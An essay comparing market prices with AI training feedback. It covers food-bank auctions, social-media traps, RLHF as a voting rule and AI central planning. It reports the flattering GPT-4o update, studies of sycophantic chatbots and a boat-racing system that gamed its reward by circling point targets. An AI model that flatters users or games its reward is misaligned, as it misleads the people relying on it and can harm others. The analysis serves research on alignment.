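Until 2005, Feeding America ranked food banks by how much food they had received relative to the number of poor people in their area, and offered the next truckload to the one at the front of the queue. By its own standard this worked very well, since a food bank with 1% more need got 1.01% more food by weight. But food banks got about three-quarters of their supplies from elsewhere, and the charity knew little about what was in their warehouses. It offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. The director there said he was "sick of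 potatoes", according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).

This is Hayek's knowledge problem on a small scale, and Feeding America asked a committee of food bank directors, staff and University of Chicago academics to solve it. Prendergast, one of the academics, describes what they did in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan, did not welcome his ideas and told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The charity also feared that if food banks had to pay in dollars, the ones with rich donors nearby would get the best food.

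So the committee invented a currency called shares. Each food bank gets shares in proportion to the need in its area and can spend them only on food in the charity's auction. Twice a day, food banks send in sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder gets the food and pays what it bid. At midnight, all the shares spent that day go back to the food banks, again in proportion to need. Small food banks can borrow shares or join together to bid for part of a truckload. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

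Surprisingly, a pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce and hardly any had enough cereal. Food banks with good supplies of their own bought a little cereal and pasta, or saved their shares, which left more for the others. Prendergast calls food banks "food poor" if they bought less than the average amount of expensive food. These food banks received 66% more of the cheap food and also 10% more of the expensive food than they had under the old system.

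In a later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimates that moving food to where people wanted it raised its value by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks saved another $16 million a year in transport because they could bid for food closer to home. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds.

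The size of the improvement is uncertain. Altmann, who built a separate model of how food banks bid, estimates in one draft that welfare is 32.7% higher than under the old system, and in another that it is 17.1% higher. Both gains are large, though, and in the draft with the higher figure Altmann estimates that about 88% of food banks are better off. Arnold became one of the auction's keenest users, and food banks were still bidding in it in December 2025.

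The auction shows that prices can bring together scattered knowledge even when purchasing power has nothing to do with wealth. Feeding America could distribute cereal without having to find out which food banks were short of it. But the auction couldn't determine how much each food bank's wants should count, so the charity decided that by estimating the number of poor people in each area.

It was also an easier problem than running an economy, because most of the food was a gift. Farmers would not grow wheat in exchange for shares that buy only donated food. In an ordinary economy, people bid with the money they receive for working and investing, so changing who has it may also change what they produce. (The auction does include one small test of this. Food banks can sell their own surplus for shares, which has added about 12 million pounds of food a year.)

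Prendergast himself advises against treating the auction as "a victory for markets per se" and gives much of the credit to details such as the loans and joint bids. It also helps that over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that is outbid for pasta today can wait for the next truck.

### Costs to people outside the trade

Even if everyone had the same amount of money, prices would miss some of what people want. People harmed by an externality may have plenty of money but no trade through which to express their objection. A man who lives above a noisy bar can refuse to drink there, but if he was never a customer, his refusal won't change the bar's sales.

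Bargaining sometimes solves the problem. The man can offer the owner money to close earlier or, if the law gives him a right to silence, the owner can pay him to put up with the noise. This works best when few people are involved. Ten fish farmers on a lake might manage it, but a million people who breathe smoke from the same power station can't, because each would rather let the others pay. A government can tax the smoke or require filters, which is largely why the air in most rich cities is now clean. Greenhouse gases are harder to control because no government has authority over everyone who emits them, and much of the harm will come after today's politicians have retired.

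Even a great admirer of markets could think they handle the risk of human extinction from AI very badly, because that risk combines all these difficulties. The harm would fall on the whole world and might come long after the profits. People also disagree about how large the risk is, or whether it exists, so voters can't easily tell whether a politician has dealt with it well.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company can make an extra $10 billion by releasing a system before testing is finished, and that doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 trillion. But if the company has 1,000 owners and managers who care only about their own lives, their share of that loss is only $10 million. They would release the system, and the threat of lawsuits wouldn't deter them because nobody would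 survive to sue.

Competition can also trap AI companies as it trapped the fish farmers. A company that finishes its tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an engineer who resigns in protest may just be replaced. Governments could let AI companies agree to slow down together, which competition law might otherwise forbid. Such an agreement would reduce innovation and raise the companies' profits, and it might make them dangerously powerful.

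How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. With these numbers, the $10 billion would outweigh the expected loss of life only if the chance of extinction were below about one in eight million. But new technology also benefits people who don't pay for it. If the company keeps only 2% of the value it creates, as in the Nordhaus estimate that Andreessen cites, the release is worth $500 billion to the world, and the threshold rises to about one in 160,000. If the risk is smaller than that, markets may develop AI too slowly.

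### Do sellers create the wants they satisfy?

So far we have assumed that people's wants come first and sellers respond to them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith questioned this order in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that in rich countries, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, both through advertising and by making people want what their neighbours have. He called this the dependence effect. Suppose a car company persuades people that their cars are too small and then sells them bigger ones. The sales don't show that people are better off than if the company had left them alone. Galbraith concluded that rich countries put too much effort into private goods and too little into public ones such as schools and parks.

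Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that very few wants are innate beyond those for food, shelter and sex, but he denied that this makes other wants unimportant. Nobody would long for novels if nobody had ever written one, and this doesn't make literature worthless. He also pointed out that no single producer determines what people want. Each company tries to influence customers, but so do its rivals, and customers can still choose between them.

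Hayek seems right that we can't judge whether a want is worth satisfying by where it came from. It may be more useful to ask whether people are glad that the product exists. Most people who read novels would not pay to live in a world without them. But some products might fail this test, such as a chatbot that people keep using because it flatters them. Sales figures wouldn't show this, because customers can choose one company's product over another's, or buy nothing, but can't choose a world in which nobody has the product.

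### Paying for everyone to log off

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment that offered students something close to that choice. It involved more than 1,000 students at American colleges and asked them to put a dollar value on three situations:

1. The student deactivates her own TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks, while everyone else carries on as usual.
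2. She deactivates her account knowing that the experimenters are also asking all the other participants at her college to deactivate theirs for money.
3. All participants at her college, including her, deactivate their accounts.

To encourage honest answers about the first situation, the experimenters told students that they would later pick an amount of money at random and offer it to a student only if her earlier answers implied that she would accept it. A student who asked for $100 when she would have accepted $50 might miss an offer of $70. For the situations that involved the whole college, the experimenters said they would carry out the deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of its students.

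The average values for people who used the apps were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

About 90% of TikTok and Instagram users would have to be paid to give up the app, so both are a great success by the usual measure. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would prefer that everyone on campus, themselves included, went without it for four weeks. The average TikTok user was $55 better off with the app than as the only person without it, but $24 worse off than if nobody had it. Being the only person without TikTok was therefore about $79 worse than nobody having it.

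Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each new user makes life a little worse for people who stay away, who miss more of what their friends are talking about. Eventually they join too, although they preferred it when nobody was on the platform. Among users who wanted everyone to quit, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. This externality is unusual because people can avoid it only by using the product that causes it.

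The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which have no social side, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or enjoyed the thought of taking away other people's phones. Students valued those apps even after taking everyone's use into account, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The results have several limits. The students are not typical of all users, and many declined to take part. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an early draft of the full study, reports that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to give their account names. Some of those who refused said they didn't want to miss out, so the people who value the apps most may be underrepresented. The draft's main sample includes only 25 students who didn't use Instagram. The students were also unsure that the deactivation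 would happen, putting the chance at about 45% on average for Instagram, although those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to quit.

While 60% of TikTok's users would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may want a temporary break from TikTok rather than its abolition. Most Instagram users did not want even the four-week shutdown, and the average of $6 is small. So the evidence that users are trapped is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, at least when judged by what they would pay.

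Besides social media, luxury brands and iPhones may be examples. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. These questions were hypothetical, so people could give the answer that sounded wiser without facing any consequences.

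Hayek's reply to Galbraith depends on customers being able to choose among rival offers. Rival offers help less here, because a student who leaves TikTok for another app still misses what her friends are doing on TikTok. Competition can even make matters worse, because a company can increase demand by improving its product or by making life more unpleasant for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages between iPhones and other phones, which some teenagers find so embarrassing that they want an iPhone. If this sells more iPhones, Apple's revenue rises just as it would if the phone had improved.

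## Does training on human feedback do for AI what prices do for markets?

Sales can mislead a company about what makes people better off, but they do at least tell it what people will pay for. The developer of a chatbot also needs to know which answers people want, and most answers have no price. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, uses people's judgements instead. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the typical procedure, which has four steps:

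1. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, and has it write two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the answer she prefers.
3. After many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point stops it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

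The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person picks A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%. The developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60 people out of 100 pick A, the best fit gives A a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

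Like the price of tin, a reward model's score summarizes the judgements of many people in a single number, and the system can respond to that number without any record of their reasons. The reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated.

Laboratories now use much more than these comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reward signals from many sources. Some signals measure whether answers are correct, safe or in line with OpenAI's written rules, and others measure whether users like them. A language model can also do the grading. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports experiments with training in which an automated judge scores answers against written criteria.

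The developer has to decide how much each signal counts, whereas in a market the balance between cheap bread and tasty bread depends on what customers will give up for each. In that respect, the developer is more like the charity that decided how many shares each food bank would get.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose 60 people would each pay $1 to get answer A instead of answer B, and another 40 would each pay $5 to get B instead of A. If everyone reliably picks their favourite, A gets 60 votes and a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But the people who prefer B would pay $200 in total to get it, while those who prefer A would pay only $60. The reward model can't reflect this difference because each click records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it.

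Feedback can capture the strength of people's preferences better when their choices are less reliable. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A by $1, the other 40 prefer B by $5, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the value in dollars as the score. Those who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B pick it 99% of the time. A gets about 44 choices and B about 56, so the fitted reward favours B by 0.24. People with weak preferences often choose against them, so weak preferences affect the totals less than strong ones. If everyone were twice as sensitive to the difference in value, A would get about 53 choices and the higher reward.

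*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Training on users' ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money.

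Counting dollars might not help these students either. Suppose 80 wealthy students would each pay $1 to avoid the information, and 20 poor students would gain thousands of dollars from it but can spare only $3 each. The wealthy students win again, $80 to $60. Counting one click per person at least treats people more equally than counting the dollars each can spend.

### Why the fitted score behaves like an election

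Siththaranjan and his co-authors call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as a rater's income, her mood or the instructions she received. They prove that if every pair of answers comes up equally often, and there is enough data, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others.

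A third answer can therefore change which of the first two wins. Suppose the 60 people rank A first, B second and a new answer C last, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A last. A beats B and C 60% of the time each. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B now scores highest, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C is nobody's favourite.

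The 60 could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. Shoppers can also misrepresent what they want, but they have to pay for what they buy.

Could a cleverer method recover the average value of each answer from the same clicks? Not in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick their favourite, no method that sees only comparisons can always rank answers by average value, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary fitting gets the ranking right if people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer. So the method is most likely to fail when some answers matter far more to particular people, as with the Pell Grants. (They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be a good thing,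 since some people have extreme preferences for dangerous things.)

Gölz and colleagues measure how much value a method can lose. They define distortion as the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the one that training produces, in the worst case. In the first example, if an answer is worth nothing to people who prefer the other one, choosing A gives a ratio of 200/60, or about 3.3. Gölz and his co-authors put every person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose by a Bradley-Terry rule, with a number β for how reliably they pick what they value more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

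(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose β = 5 and 1% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.004. When the special answer is compared with another, the 1% nearly always pick it and the 99% pick it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer wins about half its comparisons. The special answer provides about 2.5 times as much value as any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the rest.

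Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF's distortion can be about twice the bound when β is large, and can grow exponentially with β if the system has to stay close to its starting point. The exponential result requires an unfavorable case in which people mostly compare answers that the system will hardly ever give, so the scores fit those comparisons well but poorly fit comparisons between the answers it is likely to give.

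### Giving different people different answers

A market would normally supply both A and B instead of holding a vote between them. If they were two kinds of bread, a baker could bake both, and all 100 people would get their favourite. The total gain would be $260, more than either A or B could provide alone.

A chatbot can also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that uses information a service has about its users, such as their settings or earlier conversations. The method learns one policy that comes close to the best bound on distortion for every group, even when users belong to several groups at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. In the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared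 with 1.28 when everyone got the same mix.

The improvement depends on the groups being informative. If a user's settings don't help predict whether she wants A or B, the old bound applies. A baker doesn't have to predict which loaf a shopper wants, because she picks it herself.

The information that helps a chatbot serve someone's tastes also makes it easier to tell her what she wants to hear. Coffee ratings can't reveal this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Putting a matching profile of the user just before her message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points.

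### Ratings, subscriptions and the seven features

The table compares RLHF with a market on the seven features that help prices work as feedback. It treats paid subscriptions separately because they are real prices.

| Feature | Ratings used in training | Paid subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| People pay for what they ask for | A rating costs nothing | A flat fee makes each extra answer free |
| They can refuse | Raters usually pick from what they see | Customers can cancel |
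| Sellers who misjudge lose money | Low-scoring answers become rarer | The developer loses the fee |
| Sellers have rivals | The developer usually supplies both answers | Other companies offer chatbots |
| Prices can move | Scores change when the developer refits them | Fees can change, and so can usage |
| Somebody outside enforces the rules | The developer makes and applies the rules | Courts and regulators have some power |
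| People hold the purchasing power | The developer decides whose ratings count | People and firms with money count most |

RLHF does best on the third feature. Training can discourage a low-scoring kind of answer within days, whereas a bad bakery can survive for years on a good location. But the system responds to the score, so this speed helps people only if the score is right.

Hayek would probably have worried most about who does the rating, since the rater is often not the person on the spot. In one widely used dataset, HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question themselves. Someone pretending to have a troubled marriage knows much less about it than someone who has one. Ratings from real users avoid this problem but have others.

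### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

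Several changes that had looked good separately seem to have worked badly together. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

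OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had knowledge that was hard to put into a report. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that software companies have nothing like a price to bring together what their staff know about ethical problems. An engineer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but never think of this as a privacy question. Even if she does, her colleagues may discount her opinion because ethics isn't her job. At OpenAI the testers did speak up, but the company had to weigh their vague feeling against favourable numbers.

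Prices did little to correct the mistake, since a customer who pays monthly could hardly have sent much of a signal by cancelling within three days. People at the company were watching how the model behaved and what users said about it. User feedback therefore probably helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. The difference may be that users can give a reason when they complain, while a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was useful or merely pleasant.

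### Do people want to be flattered?

If people dislike flattery, competition should eventually get rid of it. The experiments disagree about whether they do.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

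The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either about as sycophantic as commercial models or much less so. People who talked to the more sycophantic version came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

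Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and choose one to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives at the end than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before.

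Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) got a more encouraging result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person said which way she was leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument supporting the person's leaning than one opposing it. But talking to it moved people away from their first leaning on average, and they became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Apparently its one-sided advice still contained enough useful information to change minds. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The extra-sycophantic version did not have this moderating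 effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again when the choice could have real consequences, though the evidence for that is weaker.

These results can be reconciled because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng's team compared roughly the usual amount of flattery with less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. People preferred the usual amount in both studies. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. They also found that their ordinary chatbot was about average in sycophancy when compared with 54 other models, and that there was no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. The subject probably matters too, since people may want sympathy when they ask about a quarrel but help with the arithmetic when they ask about an investment.

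If this is right, competition will stop chatbots from becoming ever more flattering, but it won't make them less flattering than users like. That much flattery may be harmless when users ask about investments, but when they ask about quarrels, it seems to make them less willing to apologize to the other person, who is not a customer.

Blaming human raters in general would also be too simple, because their preference for agreeable answers varied across the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of about 11 points. The gap was 9 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, and under 2 in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people from five countries. Many of the preferred answers agreed with users who were right.

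The datasets differed more when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are the most like customers, since they are real users choosing what they like, and they rewarded unwarranted agreement with these claims the most. The datasets also have different mixes of questions and users, so the raters alone can't explain the differences. A language model did the grading, but it matched human judgements in over 90% of the examples the researchers checked.

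### What a cancelled subscription can teach

A subscription has much of what a rating lacks, because the customer pays and can take the money elsewhere. It can also reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose the 100 people from the first example each pay $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $22 to them if it gives their favourite answer. If everyone gets A, the service is worth only $17 to the 40 who wanted B, so they cancel and the developer loses $800 a month. If everyone gets B, the service is still worth $21 to the other 60, so nobody leaves. The developer learns that B is the better choice, even though the ratings favoured A.

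But suppose the service is worth $30 to each of them. The wrong answer lowers that to $25 for the 40 people who get it, which is still more than the $20 they pay, so they stay and the developer learns nothing. A monthly fee covers hundreds of answers, and a cancellation shows only that the service as a whole was no longer worth the price. To find out which answers made people cancel, the developer would have to give different versions to different customers and wait to see who leaves.

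An AI company learns the most from cancellations when customers can check the product. A programmer whose code won't run knows it within minutes, and a business that buys a coding tool can count the hours it saves. But a patient who gets confident, mistaken advice about a mild symptom may recover anyway and thank the chatbot. Someone who loses a friend after a chatbot told her not to apologize may blame the friend. In both cases the customer is satisfied and keeps paying, so the payments signal to the company that its bad advice was good.

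Rivals help only if customers can tell they are better. A more honest chatbot might lose business at first, because its customers would notice the disagreement immediately and the benefits much later, if at all. Flattery may also increase demand for more flattery, much as Galbraith feared that advertising creates demand for products. By the end of the three-week trial, people using the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to their friends and family.

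Independent testing could give customers information they can't get themselves. Markets for medicines and aircraft rely heavily on such testing, and few people would want to rely on falling sales to find out which drugs are unsafe.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Drug regulators are one of the institutions that surround ordinary trade. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI training will need similar institutions, because a reward function is like an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because people can't foresee everything, some things are too costly to write down, and a court couldn't verify others. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if the peas are rotten or there is a hurricane.

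Designers of reward functions face the same difficulties. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such gaps between the reward and the intended goal are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them rather than treat them as accidents.

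They take one piece of advice from the economics of employment. If a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable parts can make the rest worse. Teachers who earn bonuses for test scores may spend their time on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. The GPT-4o update looks like a case of this. Thumbs-up clicks are easier to measure than honest advice, and the new signal based on them seems to have weakened the one that protected honesty.

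Another idea is to "sell the firm to the agent". A manager who buys the business keeps all its profits, and so has a reason to care about everything that affects them. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for the broad results of its work, such as whether users stay for years, instead of for clicks. Training would then be closer to price feedback, but it would also have the weaknesses of prices. For example, a chatbot rewarded for long-term revenue would still have no reason to correct a mistake its customers never notice.

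Their main example is a worker who earns money for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have filled the gap in her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

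A baker's customers don't have to specify that the bread mustn't contain sawdust, because food law, his reputation and probably his conscience rule it out. Prices therefore never had to carry all the information about what people want. Someone who hopes that a reward model will do for AI what prices do for bread needs it to carry information that prices don't have to carry.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms. They don't think designers can simply write the norms into the system, because whether a robot carrying boxes may break a vase depends on the situation. The boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred. An AI would have to predict how the community would judge an action in that situation, and count any expected disapproval against it. They admit that many human penalties are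 hard to apply to robots, which can't lose friends or a job.

They wrote this in 2018, when predicting the community's judgement looked like a large part of the problem. Today's chatbots can usually explain why someone shouldn't break a vase. Making a system give enough weight to such judgements is a separate task, and it can fail. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but the company still trained a sycophantic model in its GPT-4o update.

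## Could a powerful AI gather the knowledge and plan without prices?

A company whose chatbot flatters people still has to sell subscriptions to customers who can leave, whereas an AI that planned a whole economy would have no such customers. Hayek thought such planning would fail because no single mind could hold the knowledge it needs, but he was writing about human minds and government offices.

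If even a superhuman AI couldn't gather the knowledge needed to plan without prices, it would have to rely on prices and on the people whose buying and selling produces them, so those people would keep some bargaining power. An AI that could gather the knowledge could decide who gets what without giving anyone the chance to refuse. That chance is a large part of what makes markets serve people, so markets would be a poor precedent for such an AI. Someone who admires markets for Hayek's reasons, but expects AI to outgrow the limits he described, therefore has less reason to expect AI to behave like a market.

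### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in detail that AI weakens Hayek's case. They ask who should own a business's assets, such as the premises and ovens of a café chain, when no contract can cover everything that might happen.

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. Each can make an effort that no contract can require, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Each bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only part of the benefit, so all three tend to do too little. A good ownership arrangement gives them more reason to make the effort.

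The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters. Suppose an hour a manager spends learning local tastes is worth $60 when she works with headquarters on her café alone. If her autonomy is 0.2, the same hour is worth $12 without headquarters.

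The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. There are six orders. In three of them, the manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last, and her hour is then worth the same whoever owns the cafés, so these two orders don't affect the comparison.

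If she owns her café, the other four orders give her 1/2 × $12 + 1/6 × $60 = $16 for the hour. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but her work with headquarters benefits from coordination. She gets 1/6 × $60 × λ, or $10 times the coordination gain. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger reason to make the effort if the gain is above 1.6. The general condition is

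λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the cafés never weakens headquarters' reason to invest, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. Central ownership can also be better without it, because extra effort at headquarters could make up for less effort from the managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's argument. They suppose that a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she can't pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but is working with only one manager, the second café therefore adds nothing. The manager now gets $10 for her hour under central ownership and $16 if she owns her café, while headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better no matter how large the gain from coordination could have been.

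AI changes this result by making local knowledge transferable. It can digitize old records, use recordings of people at work to learn skills they can't describe, and find patterns that nobody knew about. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a customer loves peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart can now use its sales data to know better than the shopkeeper. Once headquarters can own both a café and the knowledge needed to run it, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

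Headquarters also has to be able to use what it knows. If there are N similar cafés and it can handle only K of them at once, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and autonomy of 0.2, the coordination gain must exceed 4.8 if headquarters can handle only 25 cafés, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Nobody has measured λ or α for a real economy. AI might raise α too. A café manager who uses AI to do her accounts and find suppliers might need headquarters much less. If her autonomy rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain in the two-café model would have to exceed 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local managers can also gain access to headquarters' knowledge, but they think central control will still be more attractive where assets depend heavily on one another.

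The model has no customers or rival chains, so it is about who should control a business, not whether an economy can do without prices. Its managers also agree to the ownership arrangement at the start. Under central ownership, they give up the income they could earn by leaving and taking the café with them. A firm could pay them for that, but an AI planner with enough power might never ask for their agreement.

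### From cookies to Walmart

Some firms centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock.

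Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect these cases to a broader trend toward larger firms. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Other studies they review find that firms investing more in information technology grow larger.

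Only Mrs. Fields and Walmart show decisions moving from shops to headquarters. Market share measures how much large firms sell, not who inside them makes the decisions, and it may have risen for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They also mention a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let a language model run a small online shop. The shop made no profit and the model made some absurdly bad choices, but models have improved a great deal since then.

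Walmart also plans within a market. It can see what its suppliers charge, and its shoppers can go elsewhere if it plans badly. Its success is good evidence that central planning can work at the scale of a large company, but weak evidence that it could work without market prices and shoppers who can leave.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that favour decentralization. People may keep an advantage in reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases. A remote system, such as a rover on Mars, has to act for itself when a decision can't wait for a signal to reach headquarters and come back. Contracts between AI systems would also be incomplete, so a local system might need authority to deal with surprises. Laws may require a human decision, or people may want one, as in criminal sentencing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the purely technical exceptions to centralization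 to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### Are prices waiting to be collected?

Proposals to plan a whole economy by computer are much older than today's AI. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network to the Soviet authorities in 1962. Chile tried to collect its factory data in a control room in the early 1970s, but a coup ended the project. More recently, the legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy*, claimed that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals.

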